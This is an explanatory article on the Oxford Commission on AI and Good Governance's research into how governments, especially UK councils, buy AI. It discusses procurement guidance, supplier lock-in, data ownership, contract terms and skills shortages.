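# Buying AI for public services: the research of the Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance

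## The commission and what it published on buying AI

The Oxford Commission on AI and Good Governance was a panel that studied how governments buy and use artificial intelligence (AI) in public services. The Oxford Internet Institute, a University of Oxford department for the social science of the internet, convened it in July 2020. The institute's director, Philip Howard, chaired the commission. It delivered its final report in December 2021.

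The Oxford Internet Institute's *New Commission to Address AI and Good Governance in Public Policy* (2020), the press release for the launch, lists nine commissioners. Tom Fletcher was a former British ambassador and Julian King a former European commissioner. Joanna Shields, a former UK minister for internet safety, ran the company BenevolentAI. Howard Rosen was a commercial solicitor. The academics were Philip Howard, the computer scientist Wendy Hall, Safiya Noble of the University of California, Los Angeles, Weixing Shen, dean of law at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Yuichiro Anzai, who chaired the Japanese government's council on AI strategy. A tenth member, Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's team on machine-learning ethics, is first named in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Political and civic action needed to ensure good governance* (2021), the release that accompanied the final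 report. None of the members' published biographies mentions a career in public purchasing.

The Ford Foundation and the Open Society Foundations funded the launch of the Oxford Commission on AI & Good Governance. The Adessium Foundation, Civitates and Luminate had joined them by the end, according to the commission's final report, *AI in the Public Service* (2021). Over eighteen months, the commission funded seven working papers and two opinion articles, and held eight calls with outside experts and four round tables.

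None of the seven papers deals only with purchasing. One analyses a survey of public attitudes to AI in 142 countries, and others cover Kenya, the European trade in AI surveillance and the technical standards behind the EU's draft AI law. The commission discusses buying AI mainly in its final report and three earlier papers. The opening paper, by Howard and the commission's secretary, Lisa-Maria Neudert, came out on launch day. Two more followed in April 2021. *Practical Lessons for Government AI Projects* (Ramizo, 2021) draws lessons from smart cities, where authorities use data and algorithms to manage urban life, and *Artificial Intelligence in Local Government* (Vogl, 2021) examines UK councils.

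### Why AI is harder to buy than other software

Public procurement is the rule-bound process by which a public body buys goods or services from outside suppliers. UK public bodies spend about £400 billion a year this way, according to *Departments get new procurement guidance prioritising national security* (Dunton, 2026). A supplier here is a company or other outside body that sells an AI system or service to a public body. The buyer usually issues a tender, a formal invitation to bid for a contract (the word also covers the bids), then scores the bids and signs with the winner. The procedure works best when the buyer can describe the product in advance and inspect it on delivery.

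AI often meets neither condition. Most of these systems use machine learning, in which software finds patterns in large amounts of data and improves with experience. Such a product can change after the sale because the supplier keeps training it on new data. The World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box* (2020) gives this difference from other technology as a reason for buying in stages. The UK Government's *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020) add that a system's effects often become evident only once it is running. A council can test payroll software against last month's wages, but it has no such quick check for a system that predicts which children will need help from social services. Those predictions also depend heavily on the quality of the council's own records.

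Another danger is opacity, when the buyer or the public cannot see how a system reaches its outputs because the method is secret or too complex. A related danger is lock-in, when the buyer depends on one supplier because switching would cost too much or technical barriers prevent it. The two can reinforce each other, since a rival firm will struggle to take over a system it cannot interpret.

Ramizo puts more weight on officials' training and the immaturity of the market. Ordinary civil service training may not teach officials the technical and data skills they need. Large-scale government use of AI was still new in 2021, so expectations were high and few products had a track record across different fields. He cites a 2020 survey by the research firm IDC in which nearly half of government managers reported that almost a third of their AI projects failed. Without a comparable failure rate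 for conventional IT projects, that figure doesn't show that AI is the riskier purchase.

A public body may also buy AI without meaning to. Suppliers increasingly use AI to deliver services that the buyer did not tender as AI. The UK Government's February 2025 policy note, *PPN 017 Improving transparency of AI use in procurement*, suggests that buyers should require suppliers to declare this use.

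### The principle of informed procurement

The commission first addressed these difficulties in *Four Principles for Integrating AI & Good Governance* (Neudert and Howard, 2020), which sets out four aims: inclusive design, informed procurement, purposeful implementation and persistent accountability. On procurement, Neudert and Howard argue that agencies need training for the questions AI raises, and that they should not buy a system without fully understanding the provenance of its data, its "modelled outputs" and the governance structure of the firm that makes it. They do not define "modelled outputs", but the term presumably means what the system produces and how to read it.

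Neudert and Howard argue that a government has to judge whether a system solves its problem and whether it operates legally, ethically and inclusively. But suppliers often keep their algorithms secret, and many governments lack the expertise to assess the technology anyway. Without guidelines, agencies risk buying unsuitable products from consultancies and IT firms, or building inadequate ones themselves. Neudert and Howard end their discussion of procurement with questions, including which skills and rules would let officials check that a system is lawful and works. The paper, which they call a "thinkpiece", set out these questions as an agenda for the commission's later research.

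Taken literally, the principle forbids buying AI without fully understanding it. If many governments cannot evaluate the technology, this would stop many purchases, at least until the training had taken effect. The authors do not say how much understanding is enough for a low-stakes system, such as a chatbot that answers questions about bin collections. The principle is much more useful as a list of questions to ask than as a test for when to stop a purchase.

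The commission's papers also differ on how much of a product's inner workings a buyer should be able to see. Under accountability, Neudert and Howard want transparency to extend to suppliers' proprietary algorithms. Ramizo, drawing on an interview with Singapore's government technology agency, thinks it might not be productive for governments to demand to see the algorithms, and would instead have suppliers justify the data they collect. The final report does not resolve this difference.

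The report also words its principle on procurement in two ways. In the summary, the Oxford Commission on AI & Good Governance wants purchases "guided by an informed public agency". The list of principles a few pages later requires procurement to be "transparent" and applies "informed" to implementation instead. These requirements differ, because an agency can have expertise without being open about its purchases, and vice versa. The commissioners do not explain the change, but the first wording is probably closer to what they meant. Their text under "transparent" requires an assessment of risks and benefits, which takes knowledge, and they still write "informed procurement" elsewhere in the report.

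### How strong the evidence is

Ramizo, then a doctoral student at the institute, reviewed the literature twice, first to sort government AI projects by importance and resources and then to collect good practice. He then questioned senior officials at Hong Kong's Office of the Government Chief Information Officer, the Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation and Singapore's Government Technology Agency. Officials at one of the three answered by email, which allows less probing than an interview.

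Ramizo picked administrations with a known history of running such projects. That makes sense for collecting practical advice, but it means the new evidence comes from experienced buyers describing their own methods. Ramizo did not interview suppliers or compare agencies that followed the advice with agencies that did not. Some of the recommendations on bargaining rest on the Singapore interview alone. They may well be sound, but evidence from three well-established agencies cannot show whether they would work for a small town with no data scientists.

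Vogl covers buyers who had less success, using existing sources rather than new data. He searched academic databases and news archives for work on AI in UK councils, followed up the citations, and drew common themes from the surveys, interviews and case studies he found. One advantage of this method is that it includes disappointing projects, several of which required councils to modify or drop a supplier's product.

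Vogl acknowledges that his evidence has limits. Some of the studies he combined concern data science, while others concern predictive models, automated decisions or software in general. There was also no complete public record of what councils had bought. The government's online Digital Marketplace does not cover every AI contract, and it became harder to see which projects were under way after the Cabinet Office removed data on product type in 2017. Vogl estimates that a fifth to a quarter of councils used some form of AI by 2020, but calls this figure "by no means definitive". His paper is good evidence that certain problems occur in councils, though only weak evidence of how common they are.

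The final report adds the commissioners' authority more than new evidence. They describe it as a statement of their deliberations, "not itself a literature review", and its references are the commission's own seven papers. It leaves out some of the caution in those papers. Ramizo found that bargaining power varies, and that agencies with money and expertise can negotiate from a strong position, but in the final report the commissioners treat it as "clear" that powerful technology companies have the upper hand over governments. The two April 2021 papers are the better source for details of how to buy AI, as the final report deals mostly with training, certification and new international bodies.

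### The guidance already in print

When the commission started work, two sets of guidelines on buying AI for public services had just appeared. The Office for AI, then the UK government's unit for AI policy, published the UK guidelines on 8 June 2020. It wrote them with the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, and three government bodies responsible for digital services and purchasing. The second set was the Forum's toolkit, *AI Procurement in a Box*, whose page is dated 11 June. Both came out of a Forum project called "Unlocking public sector AI".

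Staff on secondment from the Office for AI, the consultancy Deloitte and the software company Salesforce worked on the toolkit with the World Economic Forum, and another software company, Splunk, helped convene the workshops. Firms like these know the market well, but they also sell to governments, so they have an interest in guidance that makes officials more willing to buy. The Forum says openly that common-sense frameworks can overcome governments' reluctance and open new markets for companies.

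The Office for AI wrote for UK central government departments, adding that other public bodies "may also follow" its advice. The Forum addressed officials and suppliers in any country, and planned pilots with the UK, the United Arab Emirates and Colombia. Each text has ten main recommendations, and most of them match. Buyers should describe the problem and let suppliers propose the solution, check their data before going to market, assess benefits and risks early, use a team with mixed expertise, avoid lock-in, and plan for testing throughout the system's life. The UK text then covers the stages of a purchase in order, from planning to the end of the contract. The Forum gives longer explanations and a workbook with a risk assessment tool.

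Seven weeks later, Neudert and Howard wrote that guidelines for procuring AI in public service "have remained underdeveloped". Neither their paper nor Ramizo's lists either text in its references. The omission is forgivable in a paper finished that summer, but harder to excuse in December 2021, when the Oxford Commission on AI & Good Governance recommended practical toolkits for public servants without discussing the one the Forum had published eighteen months before.

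The complaint was too sweeping for UK central government, where the Office for AI had covered data, bias, opacity and the skills of the buying team, which is most of what Neudert and Howard found missing. It still held in a narrower sense, because the Office's guidelines were voluntary and there was little experience of using them. The Office called them the first of their kind and "not exhaustive". They were written for readers with a sound working knowledge of procurement rules, and councils, the buyers in Vogl's study, were not the main audience. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *AI Procurement Toolkit Published by the World Economic Forum*, pointed out that neither text replaced existing regulations.

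In *Did you use AI to write this tender?*, the procurement scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells judged an earlier edition of the UK government's policy note to be as limited as the 2020 guidelines, and thought officials would need considerable expertise to apply it. In *The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, a commentary on the government's 2025 plan for AI, Sanchez-Graells still counted the lack of a clear and consistent framework for buying AI among the public sector's weaknesses. A University of Cambridge programme, ai@cam (2026), argues that more principles from central government can add to councils' burden when they come without usable forms, templates or review procedures. The World Economic Forum returned to the subject in *Unpacking AI Procurement in a Box* (2022), which has a chapter on what governments need in place before they can adopt AI widely.

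The UK guidelines were never law, but on the available evidence they remain official advice. In December 2025 the UK Government's publication page carried no withdrawal notice and showed no update since the day of publication, although the Office for AI had promised to revise the text as practice developed. A second government page still listed the guidelines in May 2026. The policy note of February 2025 directs buyers to them, and Crown Commercial Service's *AI Buyers Guidance* names them as a key publication. According to the Government Commercial Agency's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the ordering process for its AI purchasing agreement follows them.

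The Government Digital Service's *Launching the Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) introduced a general handbook for civil servants that includes technical advice on buying AI. *Guidance for AI adoption*, also from the Government Digital Service, scheduled a revision of that advice for April 2026 and did not mention withdrawing the 2020 text. The 2020 text predates the spread of generative AI, which produces text and images, and refers readers to procurement regulations that the Procurement Act 2023 has since replaced.

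## Deciding whether to buy, and having the staff to judge

Much of the work of buying AI comes before the tender. The buyer has to define its problem, assess whether AI would solve it, check its data and choose between buying a system and building one. Each step requires staff who understand the technology, and many councils are short of them.

### The steps before a tender

Vogl's example of a well-defined problem comes from Manchester City Council, which wanted to identify households for Troubled Families, a central government programme that paid councils by results. The council built a database that combined its records, automated its searches and provided a base for predictive tools. Because the task was narrow, staff could measure success early and easily, but they could only measure whether the system found the families, not whether it helped them.

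Ramizo advises officials to ask future users what they need before choosing a technology, and warns against consultations that merely legitimise a choice already made. His example is weaker than his advice, because the Hong Kong official he quotes describes round tables and a town hall meeting that gathered views from industry and business, a narrower group than the residents who would be affected.

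The next decision is whether to use AI at all. Ramizo reports that when Jakarta's government wanted to predict which areas would flood, it chose free, open-source software over expensive AI sensors. The software models floods from residents' tweets, and he says the resulting maps are accurate enough to guide emergency teams, though they still depend on a private company's data. The UK Government tells buyers to explain in the tender why they think AI is relevant and to stay open to other solutions. The World Economic Forum advises buyers to accept a bid without AI if it solves the problem better.

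A buyer also needs data, and the UK Government says officials should not spend time discussing an AI purchase if none will be available. It wants data architects and data scientists to examine the data before the buyer goes to market. A buyer that cannot do this may make this check part of the tender instead, but that leaves a supplier to judge whether the data are good enough for its own product. The World Economic Forum lists what to look for, including missing values, unclear labels, how the data were collected and whether they represent the people the system will affect.

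A council with too few records cannot always make up the shortfall with records from other councils. Vogl describes researchers at What Works for Children's Social Care, an independent research organisation, whose models did poorly at predicting which children's cases would return or escalate. The researchers looked for more data, but councils recorded different fields, interpreted the same fields differently and set different thresholds for intervening. The researchers therefore expected pooled records to add a lot of noise along with any useful signal.

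Ramizo suggests buying a ready-made product where it is cost-effective. An agency with enough expertise can consider building its own, which gives it the intellectual property and avoids licence fees and some security problems. He also leans towards buying when a project needs a lot of hardware, except for strategic equipment such as military systems. Singapore's government technology agency combined buying and building during the COVID-19 pandemic to make a thermal camera to its own specification. It joined one company's depth-sensing camera to another's thermal chip, 3D-printed the remaining parts and used deep learning, a form of machine learning.

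Public bodies that buy AI still need technical staff. One council in Vogl's paper introduced a chatbot for planning applications and found that it depended on a hand-coded workflow. An assistant director there counted more than 600 council processes behind the part of such a system that the public sees. Another council built its own data tools so that it could explain them and avoid high maintenance costs later.

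Ramizo wants agencies to complete a detailed feasibility study before issuing any tender. Their own experts should carry it out, since outside advisers may not be objective. The study should cover costs, staffing, benefits, side effects and the severity of the risks.

The UK Government asks for an AI impact assessment, a written analysis of whom a system may help or harm and how. The assessment covers user needs, social and economic effects, existing technology, data quality and bias, unintended consequences and costs over the system's whole life. It cannot be complete at the start because the buyer does not yet know which system it will get, so officials should revisit it at set "go/no go" points and whenever the design changes substantially. The World Economic Forum adds that somebody with the power to make decisions should be responsible for each risk. Otherwise, a project may continue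 past a no-go point because nobody has the authority to stop it.

### Four kinds of project

How well an agency can follow these steps depends on its resources. Ramizo sorts government AI projects by the agency's resources and the project's importance. Resources are money, staff who understand data and AI, and enough cohesion to keep the project going through changes in government. A project is important if its failure would derail a basic function of government or damage a critical national interest.

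| Type | Resources | Importance | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reformer | High | High | Songdo, a new city in South Korea | The government has spent too much to stop |
| Steward | High | Lower | Hong Kong's release of city data to companies | Companies misuse data, for an uncertain benefit |
| Aspirant | Low | High | New Clark City in the Philippines | Outside partners gain too much control |
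| Adventurer | Low | Lower | A digital city plan for Bilaspur, India | Technology leaves the underlying problem untouched |

Both scales are matters of degree. Ramizo concedes that outsiders struggle to judge importance. Rich countries can have poorly equipped agencies, and one government may fund two projects very differently.

Some of the examples have little to do with AI itself. South Korea has put money into Songdo since 2003 despite disappointing occupancy. The planners had hoped to attract foreign firms, but China joined the World Trade Organisation in 2001 and drew much of that investment. Songdo illustrates sunk costs well, but the mistake was mainly a bet on foreign investment rather than on technology. Bilaspur is a more relevant example. India's national government ruled out spending on infrastructure and would approve only IT solutions. The city's commissioner thought the resulting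 plan irrelevant to a place that lacked transport and basic services.

Aspirant projects are the most exposed because the agency can neither judge the offer well nor easily walk away from it. In one such project, New Clark City, the Philippine government wants to relieve its overcrowded capital and create a backup seat of government for disasters. It admits that it lacks the expertise and the money, so it relies on consultants and looks to private funders for at least 60% of the cost. By contrast, a steward agency can cancel, an adventurer has little at stake, and a reformer has experts who can read the contract. An aspirant agency also runs the highest risk of lock-in, and to save money it may buy a standard product that suits local people badly.

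Ramizo tells aspirant agencies to look first for cheap and creative alternatives, as Jakarta did. That is sensible, but his other main safeguard, a feasibility study by in-house experts, requires staff that these agencies lack. Many of the councils in Vogl's paper are probably aspirant agencies, since protecting children is among their core duties and central government began cutting their grants in 2010.

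The two scales also leave out harm to the public. An anti-fraud tool might matter little to a government's core interests and still cut off a family's income by mistake. Here the World Economic Forum is more useful. Its risk variables include:

- the sensitivity and quality of the data, and whether people consented to this use;
- the degree of public scrutiny and litigation in the field;
- the number of people affected, how badly, and how vulnerable they are;
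- the financial consequences for the agency and for individuals;
- the effect on the agency's core work and jobs, and how far people check the outputs.

Spam filters rank as low-risk, and systems for policing or social services as high-risk. Chatbots seem less risky if they only provide information. Fraud detection can be high-risk where data are poor or the system singles out vulnerable groups. The World Economic Forum says the list does not settle how risky a given project is. The list also omits the buyer's competence, although a separate checklist in the toolkit covers whether the team has the right skills. A careful buyer would use both schemes, Ramizo's to judge its own position and the Forum's to judge the danger to others.

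### Finding shared houses in London

The most detailed case in the commission's work on councils concerns houses in multiple occupation, homes let to several households who share facilities such as a kitchen. Many need a licence, but some landlords never apply. When London piloted an office of data analytics, a shared service to help boroughs use their data, one project tested whether an algorithm could predict which addresses inspectors should visit first.

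Vogl reports that the data caused problems from the start. Many records lacked the unique reference number that would identify a property across systems, and staff had entered addresses incompletely or inconsistently. Information on private renting was missing. Commercial data on features such as building height came in an incompatible format.

There were also very few examples to learn from. One borough knew of as few as thirty such houses. Developers need some known cases to train a predictive model and others to test it. If they held back a fifth of the thirty for testing, each of those six houses would change the measured success rate by about 17 percentage points. Developers also needed examples of homes that were definitely not in multiple occupation for comparison, but nobody had collected that data because it hadn't seemed relevant.

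The first phase produced no successful predictions. A council employee said the borough had supplied the data the company asked for, but the model "didn't do what we hoped". A data scientist on the project did not blame the company, which lacked detailed knowledge of the borough.

Data scientists at one of the participating councils then built their own model. They worked with housing staff to decide which variables to use and which properties to include in the training and test data. Vogl reports much better results. Together with officers' local knowledge and calls from residents and councillors, the model gave staff a better idea of which properties were worth inspecting. But he gives no accuracy figures or costs for either model.

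The case shows that a supplier can receive everything it requests and still fail, because neither side knows what it should have requested. It also shows that council staff could repair the problem. It does not establish that building is better than buying, because the second team came later, chose its data differently and could learn from the first attempt. A supplier that had spent the same time with housing inspectors might have done as well. The case also doesn't show how often councils fail when they build their own software, and a council with no data scientists could not have made the second attempt. The safer lesson is to involve inspectors before anyone chooses the data, whoever writes the software.

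### Who pays for the skills

The London council could recover because it already employed data scientists. Such a council can be an "intelligent customer", a public body with enough expertise to specify, judge and supervise what it buys. In its second recommendation, the Oxford Commission on AI & Good Governance asks national governments to build this capacity, so that public servants can take a full part in designing, buying, running and overseeing AI. The commissioners accept that training takes time and money, so in the meantime they propose toolkits of good practice with "simple decision matrices", presumably grids that match a project's features to a suitable course of action. They also want each government to keep a central knowledge base so that departments can learn from each other.

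The recommendation has no budget and no sample matrix. Vogl is more specific, and four of his recommendations bear on the work before a tender:

- Central government and councils should agree minimum mandatory data standards, with extra money for councils to clean their data.
- National bodies, including the Local Government Association and the Alan Turing Institute, should write a minimum mandatory process for defining problems and evaluating projects.
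- Councils should receive dedicated resources to become "intelligent consumers and capable developers" of AI.
- A formal mechanism should link all councils, so that those without experts can draw on those with them.

Vogl's third proposal, the most important, is that councils should have protected resources for their programmers and analysts, because these posts are tempting to cut. In a 2019 conference paper, he and three co-authors called it understandable to save frontline staff first, but warned that cutting analysts could be counterproductive in the long run. Some councils already employ capable people who spend their days on routine reports, and freeing their time might be the cheapest improvement available. Vogl doesn't say how much money councils need or fully spell out who should provide it, though central government is the obvious candidate given the cuts he describes.

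Sharing expertise had already worked on a small scale. Thirteen councils used a central government grant to study chatbots together and concluded that waste and recycling was the best place to start. Vogl explains that residents ask many simple questions about it and that the service differs little between areas. The same approach would be harder in children's social care, where councils' practices differ.

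The two sets of guidance from 2020 cover procedure in more detail and funding in less. The UK Government lists seven specialist roles for a buying team, including a data scientist, a security architect and a commercial manager. A department without these specialists can consult networks elsewhere in government. It should also require the supplier to train the department's staff. If they still could not run the system alone, the department should hire people or pay for further maintenance. The World Economic Forum adds experts in ethics and human rights. It also wants the buyer to keep its expertise after signing, because developers make many value judgements while they build. This is good advice for a large department, but a small council could have nobody to fill the posts.

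Ramizo cites Malaysia as evidence that a government can create such skills. By his account, deliberate policy raised the number of data scientists there from fewer than 100 in 2014 to about 14,000 in 2020. The official he interviewed at the Malaysia Digital Economy Corporation, a government agency, added that twelve universities now offered a master's degree in data science, up from none five years earlier. This is an official's account of the government's own success, with no definition of a data scientist and no independent count. The figure also covers the whole country, so it does not show how many of the 14,000 went to work for public bodies, or whether agencies bought better systems as a result.

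### Whether toolkits can fill the gap

Later research suggests that existing written guidance offers limited help to buyers who lack these skills. In *Buying AI* (2024), the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British institute, examined 16 laws, policy papers and guidance documents relevant to councils in England, including the UK guidelines of 2020. The documents used more than 50 terms for ideas related to social benefit, 14 of them about fairness. They seldom explained how to apply these ideas during a purchase or what to do when they conflicted with saving money.

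Councils may need one impact assessment for data protection and may carry out another for equality, while the 2020 guidelines recommend a third for AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute found no clear advice on which to use or how to prioritise them, and warned that too many frameworks could overload councils and make each framework less effective. Some of the inconsistency is unsurprising, because the sample mixed general laws with technical advice, and there was no reason for an equality statute to use the same terms as an AI guide. A review of documents also cannot show how buyers cope in practice.

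The institute's second study, *Spending wisely* (Machirori and Studman, 2024), addressed that question through interviews with 29 experts from 19 organisations and a workshop with 17 participants. The researchers heard that some councils bought AI under pressure to innovate, save money and keep up, without time to examine it. Data specialists sometimes joined the discussion after colleagues had made the decision. Participants said that the guidance did not match buyers' skills, and that many buyers could not interpret the technical information in suppliers' bids. Councils therefore relied heavily on what suppliers told them.

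The authors call their project small, and its participants included suppliers, regulators and academics as well as people with council experience, so it cannot show what share of councils have these problems. Its findings still agree closely with Vogl's.

Together, the two studies suggest that toolkits can't replace expertise for long. By 2024 councils had plenty of guidance, but buyers still struggled to judge suppliers' claims. A matrix can remind an official to ask whether the training data represent local residents, but it can't help the official judge the supplier's answer. The studies did not test the commissioners' narrower idea of a one-page matrix that showed a council when to stop and call an expert. That would differ from 16 overlapping documents, and could be worth having if the council had access to an expert.

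The proposal for a shared knowledge base has stronger support. Machirori and Studman found that councils worked in isolation and repeated each other's efforts. Some suppliers exploited this by exaggerating how widely councils used their products and how well the products worked. With a reliable shared record, a buyer could check such claims by phoning a neighbouring council.

The two authors recommend a national taskforce on councils' AI purchases, with its own funding and a term of at least three years. It would clarify the guidance, gather evidence on what works, write contract templates and assessment frameworks, and design training. Vogl had proposed something similar three and a half years earlier, a formal link between all councils, but the two authors still describe the work under way in 2024 as fragmented.

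## Writing the tender and the contract

A buyer usually has the most bargaining power before it signs. Several suppliers may still want the work, and the buyer can insist on terms that let it leave later. After a few years with one system, it may have only one realistic supplier, so the first contract has to protect against lock-in.

### How a buyer becomes dependent

Councils often start to depend on a supplier when it stores their records in a format that only its own product can read. According to Ramizo, proprietary technology like this can tie a project to one company even if the results are poor or a better product appears.

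As the system runs, the supplier accumulates more data, such as predictions and corrections by staff, and perhaps a model retrained on local records. Vogl cites a finding by Nesta, a British innovation organisation, that public bodies that outsource IT may have to pay extra to get data about their own services. Staff who knew the old way of working also leave, and their successors learn only the current product. Central government had the same problem in earlier decades. By Vogl's account, departments lost IT expertise through outsourcing while their contracts kept growing, and a parliamentary committee called the result "a recipe for rip-offs" in 2011.

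Each of these losses adds to the cost of leaving a supplier. In an invented example, a council's contract is up for renewal, and a rival offers an equally good system for £50,000 a year less, which would save £150,000 over three years. Moving would cost £180,000, because the council would have to extract and convert its records, rebuild the links to other systems and retrain staff. It would lose £30,000 by moving, so it stays. Its supplier could raise the price by almost £10,000 a year and the council would still lose money by moving.

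Now suppose the original contract had a data-export clause obliging the supplier to hand over all the records in a standard, documented format. If this cut the cost of switching suppliers to £60,000, the council would gain £90,000 by leaving. The current supplier would have to charge £30,000 a year less to compete on price, so the clause could save the council money even if it never switched.

UK law can make the problem worse at renewal, because a buyer that accepted proprietary technology in its first contract may be able to award the next one without a competition. Public contracts normally require a competition, but the law allows these direct awards in limited cases. The UK Government's *Guidance* on direct awards, updated in March 2026, gives the example of a supplier that owns the rights to its software and is the only firm able to fix bugs and provide security updates. Incompatibility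 with existing equipment can also justify a direct award if a redesign would cause unacceptable cost or delay.

Before making a direct award, the buyer must consider reasonable alternatives, which may include negotiating a licence so that another firm can do the work. In most cases it must also publish a notice. Buyers can also plan direct awards from the start. The UK Government discussion paper *Using your procurement as an enabler for future direct awards* covers follow-on contracts with the existing supplier for similar services. The buyer has to announce this intention in the original tender and, broadly, make the award within five years. A follow-on award saves time, but the buyer will negotiate the second contract without rival bids, so it should settle its exit terms in the first.

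### Who sells digital services to councils

Vogl thinks suppliers' bargaining power may be growing. His evidence is council spending on the government's Digital Marketplace:

| Year | Total spending | Large firms | Small and medium-sized firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012/13 | £1.3 million | 44% | 47% |
| 2013/14 | £8.4 million | 25% | 67% |
| 2016/17 | £41.1 million | 44% | 55% |
| 2019/20 | £143.6 million | 58% | 39% |

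The remaining contracts are unclassified. Large firms' share more than doubled between 2013/14 and 2019/20, as their sales grew about fortyfold, from £2.1 million to £83 million. Smaller firms' sales also grew, about tenfold, from £5.6 million to £56 million. The increase in large firms' share is smaller if measured from 2012/13, when they already had 44%, although spending was then so low that a few contracts could have decided the shares.

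These figures cover digital services generally, not AI alone, and Vogl calls them "only illustrative". They are weak evidence of lock-in. Large firms may have gained share because councils began placing bigger orders through the Marketplace, and their combined share does not show how many were competing. A better measure of lock-in would be how often councils changed supplier at renewal and how much it cost them.

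### Keeping the data and the right to move it

Ramizo's main remedy is a contract term requiring systems to work with other products on the market, or at least to use standard technology. He also tells buyers to check that they can expand or shrink the system affordably. The interoperability requirement addresses the largest avoidable cost in the invented example, but "interoperable" is vague. Two systems may exchange addresses but lose the attached notes and corrections. Before accepting the system, a buyer could ask for a trial export and have someone other than the supplier load the file.

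The World Economic Forum is more exact about which data the buyer needs, listing the raw inputs, the processed data and the "enriched" data that the model produces. Buyers should aim for lasting ownership of the data. At a minimum, they should share ownership of the enriched data and have access to the rest. A supplier that restricts access should give a specific reason. The secrecy of its training data does not justify withholding the model's outputs. When the project ends, the supplier should delete the government's data and confirm this in writing.

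Ramizo goes further and advises agencies to transfer as little data as possible. A well-funded agency that lacks data skills could still pay to run some steps itself, such as collection or analysis. That is sound advice for an agency with money, but a small council whose supplier hosts the whole service can't easily keep its data in-house, so it will depend on export and deletion clauses.

Owning the data does not give a buyer the right to use the model. The UK Government points out that a supplier may create a new algorithm during the project or retrain an existing one on the buyer's data. It asks buyers to consider who should own the result and who could best exploit it. The World Economic Forum recommends royalty-free licences for any technology the supplier owns, and the ability to reverse-engineer an obsolete system so that others can maintain it. A permanent licence that lets another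 firm modify the model would probably be worth more to most councils than owning software they could not maintain. The UK Government also wants the contract to set out what each side must do when it ends. Otherwise a supplier could honour an export clause and still charge a lot for the work.

### Binding bids for a product that changes

Ramizo wants bids to be final and binding, so that a winning supplier can change its quality specifications only for "extremely compelling reasons". This guards against a firm that promises too much, wins, and renegotiates once the other bidders have gone. The UK Government, however, tells buyers not to expect a definite plan, because AI development is iterative and the system will change along the way.

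The two positions are easier to reconcile if the contract treats results and methods separately. A supplier can commit to a price, a minimum level of performance and help with the handover, while remaining free to change the model. The World Economic Forum suggests stating minimum performance figures in the tender and, if possible, agreeing the thresholds with bidders. But nobody may know at that stage what level of performance the data will support. In the London housing project, a binding promise of accuracy made before anyone had examined the records would have been worthless.

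Buying in stages helps because companies can make firmer promises once they have built something. The World Economic Forum describes the UK's GovTech Catalyst, in which five companies receive up to £50,000 each to build a prototype in 12 weeks. The best two then get up to £500,000 each to develop a product over a year. But the two stages can cost £1.25 million in total, which is too much for a small council with one modest problem to solve.

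*Hacks for better AI procurement*, from the Open Contracting Partnership, a non-profit that advises governments on purchasing, recommends a cheaper approach, which is to buy only what the project needs to get started, such as a pilot. StateScoop, an American news site, highlights another of the organisation's tips, to aim for shorter contracts. These give the buyer an earlier chance to leave, though this is of little use if moving still costs more than it saves. The organisation's *Is your government ready to buy AI?* (2026) adds that many governments cannot yet use the flexible methods that would help them avoid lock-in.

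### Buying in bulk

A senior official in Singapore told Ramizo that agencies gain bargaining power by combining their AI needs into bulk tenders. A supplier has more reason to offer discounts and other concessions when bidding for the whole government's business.

Bulk tenders probably favour large suppliers, since a small firm may be unable to serve every department at once. Ramizo also wants low entry barriers for start-ups and smaller companies, but does not explain how to combine these with bulk tenders. The World Economic Forum's advice has the same problem, since it suggests pooling demand for economies of scale but elsewhere recommends breaking large proposals into smaller pieces to attract small suppliers. A single bulk purchase could also deepen lock-in, because switching suppliers would mean moving every department at once or paying to run two systems.

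Agencies could instead agree common clauses on data and exit, approve several suppliers together, and then buy separately. The US state of Georgia has done something similar. The Open Contracting Partnership's *The surprising shifts in how the public sector is buying AI*, published in 2025, describes Georgia's pool of nineteen approved providers, many of them smaller firms that work less with government. The number of firms in a pool does not show which of them won work or at what price. Discounts would probably be smaller than under Singapore's approach, because no supplier could count on the full volume. For anything more complex than a standard product, smaller discounts seem worth accepting to keep several suppliers in the market.

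### Excluding suppliers that fail

Ramizo also suggests a blacklist of companies that break agreements or provide inferior AI, and an internal bulletin where agencies report poor performers. A supplier would find it harder to ignore the loss of every public customer than a complaint from one council.

The bulletin fits UK procurement law better than the blacklist does. Under Schedule 7 of the *Procurement Act 2023*, in force since 24 February 2025, a buyer may exclude a supplier whose breach of an earlier public contract led to termination, damages or a settlement. It may also exclude one that performed poorly, had a proper opportunity to improve and failed to. The law firm Ward Hadaway notes that poor performance is a new ground for exclusion, and that public bodies must now publish information on how suppliers perform. This published information is similar to Ramizo's bulletin, except that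 the public can read it too.

These grounds are discretionary. The Welsh Government (2026) describes exclusion as a "purely risk-based approach", in which the buyer may consider whether the problem is continuing or likely to recur. A buyer must also disregard a breach that it has known about, or should have known about, for more than three years. The limit is five years for poor performance, and events before the Act took effect do not count. A permanent list that automatically barred a company for one bad project would conflict with these rules.

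"Inferior AI" is the hardest case, because a supplier can meet every term of a vague contract and still leave the council with useless predictions. The council then has no breach to report and may struggle to show that performance was poor. The threat of exclusion therefore depends on measurable targets in the contract and on the buyer's willingness to act. A council that cannot afford to replace its supplier may hesitate to publish a bad assessment.

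### A standard for suppliers

Vogl would rely less on each council's bargaining. His third recommendation is to write a "workable and enforceable supplier standard" into procurement rules. Councils could then assess ready-made products against local needs, and suppliers of custom systems would have to involve local experts and users throughout development. He also wants contracts to cover open standards, open data and openness about model specifications, so that councils can check whether a system is consistent and fair.

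The duty to work with local staff is the most valuable part because it addresses what went wrong with the first housing model in London, which an open file format would not have fixed. But Vogl does not draft the standard or say who would enforce it or what the penalty would be. A council without technical staff would struggle to tell whether a supplier had complied. If compliance took a lot of paperwork, the standard might also drive away smaller firms, whose share he reports is falling.

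Other bodies have since drafted terms that buyers could use as a starting point. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* lists model texts from the EU, Australia and several non-governmental groups. *Beyond the Buzzwords*, from the European Institute of Public Administration, welcomes the EU's model clauses on matters such as data governance, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, but considers them to be at an early stage. Officials still have to turn them into technical specifications and criteria for choosing a winner. Model clauses reduce drafting work, but they are not yet the enforceable standard Vogl had in mind.

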